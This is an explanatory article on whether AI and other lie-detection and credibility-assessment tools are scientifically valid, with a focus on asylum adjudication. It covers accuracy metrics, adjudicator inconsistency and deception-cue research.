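# The scientific validity of AI systems that judge human credibility and deception

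## What credibility-judging systems do and what it means for one to be valid

AI credibility assessment uses software to judge whether a person is telling the truth, or whether an account deserves belief. The software takes in data from the person, such as a pulse reading, video of the face, a voice recording or a written statement, and returns a score, a label or a flag for someone to investigate. Police forces, employers, border authorities and security-vetting agencies have used or tested such systems.

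Attempts to detect lies with machines predate AI. The polygraph, which appeared in the 1920s, records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. According to *The emergence of “truth machines”?* (Oravec, 2022), with AI systems, sensors can collect data remotely and unannounced, without being attached to the subject, and software trained on examples of lying takes over part of the examiner's work. Much of the demand for these systems exists because people are bad at detecting lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier meta-analyses in which people, including professionals, often did no better than chance.

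Refugee status determination is the procedure by which a state or UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, decides whether a person is a refugee. It is an unusually hard setting for a credibility-judging system. The claimant may have fled without documents. The adjudicator (the official, board member or judge who decides the claim) often has little evidence besides testimony, and seldom learns afterwards whether it was true. An adjudicator who wrongly disbelieves a claimant may make a false denial, which means refusing protection to someone entitled to it.

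### Four things a system might be judging

Suppose a woman tells an asylum interviewer that police detained her in March 2021. They detained her in May, but she has misremembered the month and believes what she says. The interview also visibly frightens her.

Her statement is false about the month, but she is not lying. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead, and she made an honest mistake. She seems nervous, even untrustworthy, but that does not establish whether her statement is false or whether she is lying. The adjudicator may well be right to accept that police detained her, if the rest of the evidence supports the detention and the exact month matters little to the decision.

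In law, a statement's credibility is whether a decision-maker should accept it as fact on the available evidence. An adjudicator may therefore find a true account not credible because too little evidence supports it, or accept a false account that is well constructed.

"Credibility" has a different meaning in security work. A US Defense Department directive, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program* (2007), defined credibility assessment as a field that uses physiological reactions and behavioural measures "to test the agreement between an individual's memories and statements". By that definition, the woman with the wrong month should pass, because her statement matches her memory. A developer could therefore build a tool that fully meets the military definition but is of no use to an asylum tribunal, because it doesn't address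 the adjudicator's question.

The four questions also require different evidence. A police record could show that the month is wrong. To show that she lied, someone would need evidence of what she believed when she spoke. Observers could rate how nervous she looked. Whether to accept her account depends on the law and on everything else in the file, so measurements of her body or her words are not enough to decide it.

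### The systems, by what they take in

Polygraphs measure bodily signals, but *Lie Detection* (Verschuere, 2024) points out that no physiological response is unique to lying. Sweating, for example, can increase because of a lie or an emotional thought. The most common polygraph test therefore compares reactions to the relevant question, in effect "Did you do it?", with reactions to control questions, such as whether the person ever told an important lie. A stronger reaction to the relevant question counts as deception. The current AI example is Polygraph Next, a Pentagon programme for contactless readings and machine-learning scoring. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Congress had not yet approved the programme's five-year budget request in September 2026.

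Layered Voice Analysis, which Verschuere describes as widely used by US police, infers dishonesty from vocal features such as pitch, intonation and rhythm. Silent Talker uses face and eye movements in video. *Detecting Deception*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study in which an avatar asked 100 volunteers what they had packed in a suitcase. Half were told to lie. Silent Talker coded 36 face and eye movements in each frame, and other algorithms learned from that data.

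Loconte and colleagues describe the usual steps for judging text with a trained classifier. Researchers collect statements and label each one truthful or deceptive. They turn the words into numbers by counting certain types of words, counting short word sequences, or using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A model then learns which numerical patterns go with which label and applies them to new statements. In a recent example, Spain's National Police used VeriPol to look for false reports of violent robbery. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish National Police Halts Veripol, Its Flagship AI To Detect False Reports* reports that the police presented it in 2018 as more than 90% accurate. The interior ministry, responding to a request described in Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), said the police stopped using it on 21 October 2024.

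Some people use general language models to judge credibility, without training them on labelled lies. The user pastes in a statement and asks the model whether it is true. Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested this in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* with 700 statements and four models, including GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unaided, the models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people typically are. Letting them first look up passages from the research literature on deception made no difference (54.5%).

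Some tools summarise or check asylum claims before an official decides them. The UK's Asylum Case Summarisation tool, in full use since April 2026 according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), condenses interview transcripts. The Home Office describes it as an aid that cannot replace any part of the decision. In the United States, according to a government description quoted by Refugees International, a tool called Asylum Text Analytics has scanned the narrative sections of asylum forms for shared wording that might indicate plagiarism. Neither tool judges whether an applicant is truthful, but both can affect that judgement. A summary that leaves out a detail makes an account look less detailed, and shared wording might come from a fraudulent template or from two honest applicants who used the same interpreter.

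These systems all measure something other than what their users want to know. The polygraph measures arousal, a text classifier measures how closely a statement resembles those that somebody labelled deceptive, and a similarity tool measures overlapping wording. Users must infer from these measurements whether someone is lying, and the concepts of validity exist for testing such inferences.

### Reliability and validity

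Reliability means repeatability. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) separates several forms of it: the same person gets the same result on a second test, different examiners draw the same conclusion from one test, and different questions about the same event give consistent results. Software easily achieves some of this, since a fixed classifier gives the same transcript the same score every time. But a second interview, or a second interpreter, would produce a different transcript of the same person's story, and the score might change with it.

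A measure can also be perfectly repeatable and measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it should. The simplest form is criterion validity, usually called accuracy, which is how closely the results match the facts the test is supposed to detect. Checking it requires first deciding which facts those are, and the Council found that the US Department of Energy had not done so when it screened staff at its weapons laboratories. Officials told the Council's committee that they were looking for serious security breaches, not minor infractions. Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 showed a "significant response", and the programme cleared them after they admitted to minor infractions. If the target was serious breaches, those were 85 false alarms (assuming nobody was hiding something worse), but examiners seemed to count them as successes. Yet if someone who had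 committed the same kind of infraction showed no such response, examiners seemed to count that as a success too, as though the target were now serious breaches only. Almost any test will look accurate if the criterion changes to fit the result.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The Council looks for it in the explanation of why a test works, with evidence for each step. The usual theory of the polygraph is that lying causes psychological arousal, which causes bodily arousal. The machine records the bodily arousal, and a formula turns the recording into a judgment. The Council found weak points in this theory. Bodily signs of arousal vary a great deal between people, there is no good evidence that deceiving means the same thing psychologically to everyone, and people become aroused for reasons other than lying. A truthful person can fail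 solely because they dread a false accusation.

The Council accepted that a test might be accurate enough to be useful in certain settings without a well-supported theory behind it. But such a theory gives users grounds to trust the test on people and in situations where it hasn't been tried. This matters especially in asylum work, where adjudicators rarely find out who was telling the truth and so have little track record to rely on.

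External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, languages, stakes and settings other than those in the study. Wasiq Khan, who led the suitcase experiment, told Communications of the ACM that a volunteer who lies on instruction, with no consequences, may not show the cues that a real liar would. Language is another limit, since 237 of the 289 research reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used English-language data. A classifier built on English hotel reviews might still work on the interpreted testimony of a Tigrinya speaker, but researchers would have to test it on such testimony to show that.

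### Counting right and wrong answers

Take 100 invented accounts, 20 of them deceptive and 80 truthful, and a system that flags the ones it scores as lies.

| | Deceptive | Truthful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of lies that the system flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of truthful accounts that it does not flag, here 60 of 80, also 75%. The 20 truthful accounts that it flags are false positives.

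An official reviewing a flagged file needs to know the system's positive predictive value, the share of flagged accounts that are deceptive. Here it is 15 of 35, or about 43%, so most of the people this system flags are telling the truth, even though it classifies three quarters of liars and three quarters of truth-tellers correctly. Positive predictive value depends on the base rate, the share of accounts in the tested population that are deceptive, and it falls as lies become rarer.

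Developers usually advertise the percentage correct, which is 75% here (15 plus 60). A system that never flagged anybody would score 80% on the same accounts. The same problem occurs in real research. Loconte and colleagues estimated average accuracy at 83.6% when nine in ten statements in a dataset belonged to one class, which is worse than the 90% a system would score by always naming the larger class.

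Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off. Most systems produce a graded score, and someone decides how high it must be before the system raises a flag. A lower cut-off catches more liars but also flags more truthful people. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of liars caught against the share of truthful people flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful account. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

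The Council worked through the example of a test with an area under the curve of 0.8. At a balanced cut-off, the test correctly classifies 72.5% of deceptive people and 72.5% of truthful people. A "friendly" cut-off flags only 12% of truthful people but catches half of the liars. A "suspicious" one catches 88% of the liars but flags half of the truthful people. The area under the curve is the same in all three cases, so a vendor who quotes only 0.8 has not said whether the product will wrongly flag one truthful claimant in eight or one in two. The Council called such cut-offs policy choices and found that the agencies running polygraph programmes had little awareness of the concept.

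With a language model, the choice of how readily to classify people as untruthful may be hard to see, because there is no explicit setting for it. Markowitz and Levine gave their models material from seven theories of deception. Accuracy hardly changed across theories, but the share of statements classified as truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. Whoever picks the material is in effect setting how many people the system will classify as untruthful, perhaps without knowing it.

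### The conditions a valid system must meet

Each requirement depends on the ones before it, so meeting a later one cannot make up for failing an earlier one. For example, high accuracy against the wrong labels is not evidence that a system is valid.

1. The people who want to use the system must say which of the four questions it answers, precisely enough that evidence could prove an answer wrong.
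2. Something observable has to differ between lies and truths, whether in the body, in behaviour or in the account itself. The psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, whose work the University of Würzburg's *Warning from the Scientific Community* (2024) presents, argue that AI lie detection assumes a cue, or a combination of cues, unique to deception. Decades of research have not found one, and no theory convincingly predicts one.
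3. Researchers need cases with ground truth, which is knowledge of whether a statement was true or a lie that does not come from the judgment under test.
4. The system must be accurate on those cases, including people whose data its developers never used, and the cases must resemble the people and interviews it will meet in service. Suchotzki and Gamer ask for large and diverse data and for validation on an independent set.
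5. At a realistic base rate, the number of truthful people it flags must be one that the decision can tolerate. If it is not, a narrower claim (that two dates in a file conflict, say) may still pass where "this person is lying" fails.
6. The evidence for all this has to satisfy the court or tribunal that relies on the result, and once the system is running, someone must still be able to discover its mistakes.

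## Stating what is to be judged: credibility in refugee decisions

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. They must also be unable, or unwilling because of that fear, to seek that country's protection. The adjudicator must use the claimant's testimony to reach a finding on each part of this definition. Whether the claimant is telling the truth matters a great deal for some findings and hardly at all for others.

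### From the interview to the decision

A hypothetical asylum claimant, a trade union organiser, says that police in his country detained and beat him after a strike, and that they came looking for him again after his release. But he lies about his route, saying he flew directly to the country where he is claiming asylum. He spent five months in a third country on the way, and he hides this because he is afraid that officials will send him back there.

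Under the checklists in UNHCR's *Beyond Proof*, a guide to credibility assessment in EU asylum systems, the authority tells the applicant what he must do to substantiate his claim, and how, before anyone asks him about the strike. It also gathers basic information such as his age, health, education and social status, which affects how much an interviewer can reasonably expect him to know. At the interview, an official asks for his story and should point out anything that looks contradictory so that he can explain it.

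The adjudicator then picks out the material facts, those that bear on the definition. Here they are the union work, the detention and beating, the reason for them, and the later visits by police. The adjudicator weighs the evidence on each fact and accepts or rejects that fact. In *Assessment of Credibility under the EU Qualifications Directive*, a presentation of judicial criteria, Mackey calls the result the claimant's "accepted profile".

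The adjudicator waits until then to ask what could happen to a person with this profile if he went home. The answer depends on how the authorities treat union organisers now, and on whether anyone there could protect him. Even if he is sincere, his fear may not be well founded, for example if the government he fears has since fallen.

Suppose a fingerprint database now shows that he was in the third country. The adjudicator knows that he lied, but his route has no bearing on whether police beat him or would do so again. If the adjudicator accepts those facts and finds a real risk, he is a refugee. The adjudicator may reasonably give less weight to his unsupported statements because of the lie, but real refugees have the same motive as others to hide a transit country. Even a lie detector that never made a mistake would flag this man, and an adjudicator who refused him because of the flag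 would make a false denial.

Conversely, a claimant who truthfully describes threats from a moneylender would pass the same perfect test but might still not be a refugee, because the moneylender's motive is unrelated to any of the Convention's grounds.

### The indicators

Mackey's criteria for deciding whether to accept a claimant's statements include internal consistency, external consistency, plausibility and sufficient detail. UNHCR and EU guidance use much the same indicators. The organiser's account is internally consistent if he gives the same version on his form and at interview. It is externally consistent if it fits other evidence, such as news reports of the strike. It is sufficiently detailed if it includes what someone who was there could be expected to describe, perhaps the cell or the questions police asked. Plausibility is the hardest to define, because it depends on what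 the adjudicator assumes police, or frightened people, would do. Psychologists who study memory and trauma have tested whether such features separate true accounts from false ones, but for the guidance to work, they need to do so only roughly, as part of a larger assessment.

Demeanour, meaning how the claimant looks and behaves while speaking, is a much less accepted basis for judging credibility. UNHCR and EU guidance warn against relying on it, but adjudicators still do. Baade and Gölz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases*, studied 236 court decisions and found that judges used consistency, detail and the timeliness of the claim, but also conduct-based criteria that the scientific literature has thoroughly discredited. In the United States, the REAL ID Act of 2005 lists "demeanor, candor, or responsiveness" among the things an adjudicator may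 consider.

*Investigating Deception Findings* (Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie) examined 120 rejected claims in Canada and analysed the reasoning in 89 written decisions. The most important inferences behind a finding of deception came from inconsistencies, supporting evidence that proved little, and how the claimant had responded to danger. The last of these is a plausibility judgment. An adjudicator who reasons that a man in real danger would have left sooner is relying on a belief about how people in danger behave, and may never write that belief down. A developer who wanted to automate the inference would have to state the belief explicitly and show that it was true.

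### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

The claimant does not carry the whole burden of establishing the facts. Article 4 of the EU's Qualification Directive made it the state's duty to assess the relevant elements of an application, with the applicant's cooperation (Berlit, Doerig and Storey, 2015). A regulation adopted in 2024 has since replaced the directive. The assessment also had to take account of the applicant's personal circumstances. Berlit and colleagues give the example of a man who does not mention his sexual orientation when officials first ask for the basis of his claim. Disbelieving him merely for that would be an error. Software that treats late disclosure as a sign of lying would make the same error.

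The standard of proof for future persecution is low. The US Supreme Court, in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), accepted that a fear can be well founded even if the chance of persecution is one in ten. Australian law uses the test of a "real chance". Countries differ on the standard for past events. Canadian adjudicators decide whether these events are more likely than not to have happened, a standard called the balance of probabilities. British adjudicators applied the lower standard to both past and future events until the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 introduced the balance of probabilities for some of the factual questions.

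The standard of proof affects the outcome. Suppose an adjudicator thinks there is a 40% chance that police detained the organiser. On the balance of probabilities, the adjudicator must disregard the detention, and the claim may fail as a result. On the lower standard, the adjudicator still considers it when assessing the risk of return. So even if a system gave a perfectly accurate probability that a statement was true, the adjudicator would still need to know how high a probability the country's law requires before deciding whether to accept it.

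Claimants often cannot produce documents, so adjudicators may give them the benefit of the doubt. Under UNHCR's *Handbook*, the adjudicator does this after the available evidence has been gathered, if the claimant seems generally credible and the account is coherent, plausible and does not contradict known facts. The EU directive had a similar rule, which let a statement stand without documents if the applicant had made a genuine effort to support the claim and met several further conditions. Under both rules, some of the unproved statements that adjudicators accept will be false. According to Evans Cameron's *Risk and the Reasonable Refugee*, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal regards disbelieving a truthful claimant as a worse mistake than believing a liar.

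### How much depends on who decides

Drawing on experience of deciding protection claims for the Australian government, Hollins (2023) writes in *Possible, Probable, Plausible* that two decision-makers can read the same interview transcript and reach opposite conclusions about credibility. Several researchers have tried to measure how often the choice of decision-maker affects the result.

The best-known attempt is *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007). It uses US government records from 1999 to 2005, covering 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, on nationals of eleven countries that produce many valid claims, and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Asylum offices and immigration courts mostly assign cases at random, and the design relies on this. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* compares the approach to a drug trial,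 with judges in place of drugs. Given enough cases, every judge in a court receives an equivalent mix, so differences in the strength of claims cannot explain why one judge grants asylum far more often than another.

Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* later used a smaller part of the court data, 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. For Canada, the legal scholar Sean Rehaag gave figures for 2017 in testimony available on openparliament.ca.

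| Decision-makers | Claims | One granted | Another granted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers in one US asylum office | Chinese | 0% | 68% | Ramji-Nogales and colleagues |
| Immigration judges, Miami | Colombian | 5% | 88% | Ramji-Nogales and colleagues |
| Immigration judges, New York | Chinese | 2% | 89% | Fischman |
| Canadian first-instance members | All | 19% | 97% | openparliament.ca |
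| Canadian appeal members | All | 8% | 61% | openparliament.ca |

The US gaps extend beyond extreme pairs like these. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50% of that average, and in New York the judges' rates were spread evenly across the range. The Canadian figures need more caution because they mix claimants from different countries. Rehaag told parliamentarians that country of origin and other factors might explain some of the gap, but that "massive variations" remained after he accounted for them.

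None of these figures isolates credibility. To grant a claim, an adjudicator must both believe the claimant and find that the story, if true, meets the legal definition. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected the first judgment to vary more than the second because it is more subjective, but their records contain only the final outcome. Some of the spread in New York could come from judges who would have agreed about who was lying but read "well-founded fear" differently. The US records are also about twenty years old, so they are better evidence of how much adjudicators can differ than of how much they differ today.

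### What disagreement shows about error

These gaps give a minimum for how often judges would disagree, not an error rate. Fischman used judges' grant rates to put limits on inconsistency, the share of cases that two judges would decide differently if both heard them. Nobody can observe inconsistency directly, because only one judge hears each case. If one judge would grant a share *p* of a set of cases and another would grant a share *q* of the same set, they would disagree on at least the difference between *p* and *q*, and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

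If the two Miami judges, who granted 5% and 88% of Colombian cases, received the same mix of cases, they would therefore disagree on between 83% and 93% of them. Equal grant rates are not evidence that judges agree, because two judges who each grant 50% might agree on every case or on none. Fischman estimated that average inconsistency across all pairs of judges in the New York data was between 29% and 52%.

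Inferring error from inconsistency requires an assumption about the law, here that every case has exactly one right answer. In one of Fischman's examples, seven judges grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of the same kind of case. If the right rate is 30%, the judge who grants 60% must be wrong at least 30% of the time, and the judge who grants 10% at least 20% of the time. The average gap across all seven judges is 12.9%, and any right rate other than 30%, the middle judge's rate, would make it larger. If the judges hear equal numbers of cases, at least 12.9% of the court's decisions are therefore wrong.

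The same calculation implies that at least 20% of decisions on the New York claims were wrong. This minimum falls if some cases have no single right answer because the law leaves them to the judge's discretion. If a fifth of the cases are like that, at least 10% of decisions were wrong. If no judge ever erred, the law must have left at least 84% of the cases to the judges' discretion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were applying a legal test at all.

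These are minimums, and they don't identify which judges are wrong. The judge who granted 2% or the one who granted 89% may have been the outlier, or the court as a whole may have been too harsh or too generous. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who are perfectly consistent because they decide every case in the same wrong way. If a third judge who is always right joins them, the court's error rate falls even though its decisions become less consistent.

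Comparing grant rates also misses disagreement between judges who are equally generous. In the usual model, every judge sees the strength of a case perfectly, and judges differ only in how strong a case they require. The economist Norris also allows for judges misperceiving the strength of a case, some by more than others. *Judicial Errors*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, uses the multiple stages of Canadian refugee appeals to detect this kind of disagreement. It estimates disagreement in at least 17% of appeals, where existing methods would have given about 7%.

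A 17% disagreement rate is large given that judges approved only 14% of appeals on average. If two judges each approve 14% and disagree on 17%, the second would approve fewer than four in ten of the appeals that the first approves.

### Whether AI belongs in this judgment

These numbers are the best argument for using software in refugee decisions. If the result depends on which official handles the case, a scoring rule that treats every case alike would remove that element of chance. Consistency also has some value even when nobody can tell which decisions are right, because people in the same position receive the same treatment and can predict what it will be. Verfassungsblog's *What "Real Risk" Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), by the legal scholars Maya Ellen Hertz, William Hamilton Byrne and Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen, accepts part of this argument. They write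 that AI might correct for systematic errors and detect patterns across a caseload that no individual official could see.

How much the software would help depends on why adjudicators disagree. If the cause is noise, such as a tired judge missing a document, software that reads every page could reduce both error and inconsistency. But if adjudicators hold different views about how a truthful person behaves, the software has to apply one of those views. Hertz and colleagues point out that there are no clear and binding standards for assessing credibility that would settle which view to use. They add that there is no ground truth against which to measure a model's performance, and that a model trained on past decisions may reproduce their biases.

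If software that exactly copied the middle judge replaced all seven of Fischman's judges, inconsistency would fall to zero. The error rate could fall or rise, and we could not tell which from the grant rates. Errors could also become harder to correct. At present, a second judge may believe a claimant whom the first wrongly disbelieved. If the same model advises at both stages, the second decision will probably repeat the first mistake.

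Hertz and colleagues also argue that current AI performs poorly on individual predictions when the threshold is a low probability, and that large language models tend to make up an answer instead of indicating uncertainty. This criticism applies more to forecasting persecution than to findings about the past, and better models might overcome some of it. However, better models would not supply the missing legal standard or show which past claimants had told the truth. A developer would have to answer those two objections first.

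Hertz and colleagues favour applying the tools to the decision-makers instead. Software could alert an official whose run of rejections departs sharply from the average, offer an alternative explanation for each possible outcome, or search a transcript for translation errors. None of these requires a verdict on whether the claimant is lying. The first assumes that the average is a sensible reference point, which the New York data give no particular reason to believe.

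### Judging claims on paper

For decades, US asylum officers interviewed people who applied on their own initiative, outside removal proceedings. *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026), an interim rule from the US immigration agency, USCIS, took effect on 28 July 2026. Officers may now send these cases to immigration court without an interview, based only on the written file. USCIS still interviews applicants before it grants or denies asylum. The Department of Homeland Security estimates that the rule could affect 132,167 new applicants a year and up to 444,724 of the 1.43 million pending cases.

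USCIS says it could scan applications electronically for details such as the date of entry, the filing date and security-check results, after which an officer would review the file. The rule does not introduce software that judges credibility. It mainly targets applications that missed a one-year filing deadline. Of the late or undated applications filed in fiscal years 2021 to 2025 that officers referred to court after an interview, 77% were referred because of the deadline, and USCIS concludes that interviews rarely change the outcome of such cases.

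However, officers granted asylum in 14,254 of these applications, more than the 12,974 they referred because of the deadline. Some of the successful applicants may have left the entry date blank or written it wrongly, and about 94% of the applications were still pending, so the completed ones may not be typical. Even so, a scan for dates would flag many people who won asylum under the old procedure. An officer reading the file might spot the exception or ask for more evidence, but the rule does not require officers to ask.

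USCIS accepts that officers may refer some people by mistake, but says an immigration judge will consider their claims afresh. The judge may not hear testimony either. According to a footnote in the rule, cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS allows asylum officers to bypass some interviews* (2026), recent changes allow immigration judges to deny some claims without a hearing.

The rule also no longer requires officers to include an assessment of the applicant's credibility in a letter referring a case to court, though a denial letter must still include one. USCIS says this lets officers concentrate on the reason for the referral, and that they may still discuss credibility when it is the reason. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, objects that the new wording would let an officer refer someone for lack of credibility, based on the documents alone, without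 stating any assessment. The text of the regulation does seem to allow this, whatever USCIS intends.

Legal aid and advocacy groups sued in Washington, D.C., on 19 August 2026, according to Florence Project's *Immigrant Rights Groups Sue to Protect Due Process for Asylum Seekers* (2026). In the complaint, Immigration Equality (2026) and the other plaintiffs call testimony the most critical evidence in an asylum case. The government has replied that the groups lack standing, as Law360's *DOJ Says Groups Can't Halt Rule Skipping Asylum Interviews* reports.

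Deciding on paper helps accuracy in one way, because demeanour cannot mislead the officer, but it weakens the indicators that the guidance recommends. If the date on the form differs from the date in the attached statement, the cause may be a lie, a translator's slip or a typing error, and an interviewer can ask the applicant about it. A thin account may mean that nothing happened, or that the applicant did not know how much to write. Software that scored the written file would have the same problem. Its score would also partly reflect a helper's writing if a lawyer, a relative or a paid form-filler had chosen the words.

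## Checking whether lying leaves detectable signs

Anyone who builds a lie detector assumes that lying changes something that a camera, a microphone or a careful reader can pick up. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades, mostly by asking volunteers, usually students, to lie or tell the truth about their opinions or about something they have just watched. They then measure whatever might differ between the two, such as glances, pauses, hand movements or the number of details in the story.

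### How far liars and truth-tellers differ

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) pooled this work in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, using 1,338 estimates for 158 cues from 120 independent samples. Many cues had no discernible link to lying, and many others only a weak one. Liars did not reliably avoid eye contact, fidget or blush. On average they were a little tenser, with higher voices and wider pupils, and their stories contained less detail and made slightly less sense.

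Researchers usually express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) within the groups. Across 88 of the cues, the median *d* was about 0.10. For example, *d* would be 0.10 if truthful people gave 50 details on average and liars gave 49, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. If the counts in both groups follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, the two curves overlap by 96%.

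The best cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 49.5 details. With equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, calling everyone below it a liar gives

accuracy = Φ(*d*/2) = Φ(0.05) ≈ 52%,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its mean. Among 100 liars and 100 truthful people, this rule catches 52 liars and wrongly flags 48 truthful people. A coin toss would on average catch 50 and flag 50.

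The amount of detail in a statement distinguishes lies from truths better than the median cue does. It had a *d* of 0.30 in the same meta-analysis, which gives 56% accuracy. A cue would need a *d* of about 1.35 to reach 75% on its own, and about 2.56 to reach 90%.

### How well people do

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without training, polygraphs or other aids. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute. On average, judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard, a tendency researchers call truth bias.

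Because of truth bias, the percentage of correct judgments depends on how many people are lying. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the same judges would be right about 60% of the time if almost nobody lied and about 48% if almost everybody did, with no change in their ability to tell liars from truth-tellers. They also measured that ability directly, as the gap in apparent honesty between truth-tellers and liars. The gap averaged 0.24 on a scale like that of *d*, which is equivalent to 55% correct by the formula above.

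Seeing the speaker helped very little. Judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. People did better reading a transcript than watching silent video in experiments that compared the two directly.

Professionals had no clear advantage. In 20 comparisons where police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other presumed experts assessed the same statements as non-experts, the difference in accuracy was close to zero and slightly favoured the non-experts. Across the wider literature, experts were more suspicious than non-experts but no more accurate once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between studies. *Police officers' beliefs about, and use of, cues to deception* reports that the cues officers said they used were unrelated to their accuracy. So an officer who explains a method clearly and confidently has not shown that it works.

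Training programmes have also had limited success in improving deception detection, according to Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. They describe one method that takes three weeks to learn and uses 52 cues, and a US$900 million American programme that trained airport staff to screen passengers using 92 cues.

A few studies report that people can detect 70% or more of lies. Bond and DePaulo think chance is the most plausible explanation, because the unusual results come from studies with few judgments, while the largest studies have results near the average.

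A more serious objection is that laboratory lies don't matter much to the people telling them. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges found motivated lies slightly easier to distinguish from truths, though comparisons between studies showed no such advantage. DePaulo and colleagues likewise found stronger cues among motivated speakers. But motivation also made people look less honest whether or not they were lying. Judges of silent video believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and only 47% of motivated ones. Higher stakes could therefore lead a detector to catch more liars but also to flag more truthful people, including refugees frightened of being sent home.

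### Wrong cues or weak cues

People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because the signs are too weak to help anyone. Developers could easily address the first problem by programming software to ignore eye contact and count details instead, but the software could not make weak signs stronger.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, separated the two explanations with the lens model, a framework devised by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, a judge never sees the truth directly, only cues that are imperfectly related to it. If the errors in the two statistical predictions below are unrelated, the judge's accuracy is a product of three quantities:

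accuracy = (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict the judge's verdicts) × (how closely the two predictions match).

Each term is a correlation. The first would be 1 if a statistical formula could work out from the cues exactly who was lying. The second would be 1 if the judge applied the cues with perfect consistency. The third would be 1 if the judge gave the cues the same relative weights as the best formula.

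Hartwig and Bond took the first term from 59 samples of speakers and the second from 30. They already had an estimate of overall accuracy, so they solved for the third:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

The match of 0.93 means that people already weigh the cues roughly as they should. Weighing them perfectly would raise accuracy, measured as a correlation, only from 0.21 to 0.23. If people also became perfectly consistent, it would rise to 0.36, the most these cues allow. That corresponds to roughly 65% correct when half the statements are lies. In 249 studies of other kinds of human judgment, the cues predicted the truth much better, with an average correlation of 0.80.

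The individual cues show where people make mistakes in judging who is lying. A positive number in this table means that more of the cue is associated with lying, or with being judged a liar.

| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detail | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Gaze aversion | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Delay before answering | −0.02 | 0.18 |
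| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

People are mostly right about whether a cue suggests lying or honesty, but they treat weak cues as strong ones. Across 57 cues, the average strength of the correlation was 0.09 with actual lying and 0.25 with being judged a liar. Competence is a serious exception. Judges strongly distrust people who seem incompetent, but liars seemed no less competent than truth-tellers in the three small studies that checked.

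The figure of 0.93 is less certain than the rest because it assumes that the errors are unrelated. When Hartwig and Bond instead used a typical error correlation from other fields, the match fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. Poor use of cues would then explain more of people's mistakes in judging deception. The 0.36, which limits software relying on these cues, would stay the same.

### How much of the cue evidence is real

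Even 0.36 may be an overestimate. In 2019 the psychologist Timothy Luke used computer simulations to examine how publication bias and small samples could have distorted the research on cues. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true effect and can therefore measure how far the published average is from it.

Small studies and selective publication can make a cue to lying look stronger than it is. Suppose the true effect of a cue is *d* = 0.10 and each study compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. Chance alone can produce large differences between groups that small, so a result is statistically significant only if the observed *d* is about 0.64 or more. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate in the right direction will be at least six times the true effect, and a meta-analysis that averages those estimates will also be too high. To have an 80% chance of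 detecting the true effect, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group.

Luke concluded that many published cue effects may be greatly inflated, and that the literature contains too little information to tell whether any particular effect is real. Small effects could be real but unproven, but Luke wrote that "if strong cues existed, we likely would have found them by now".

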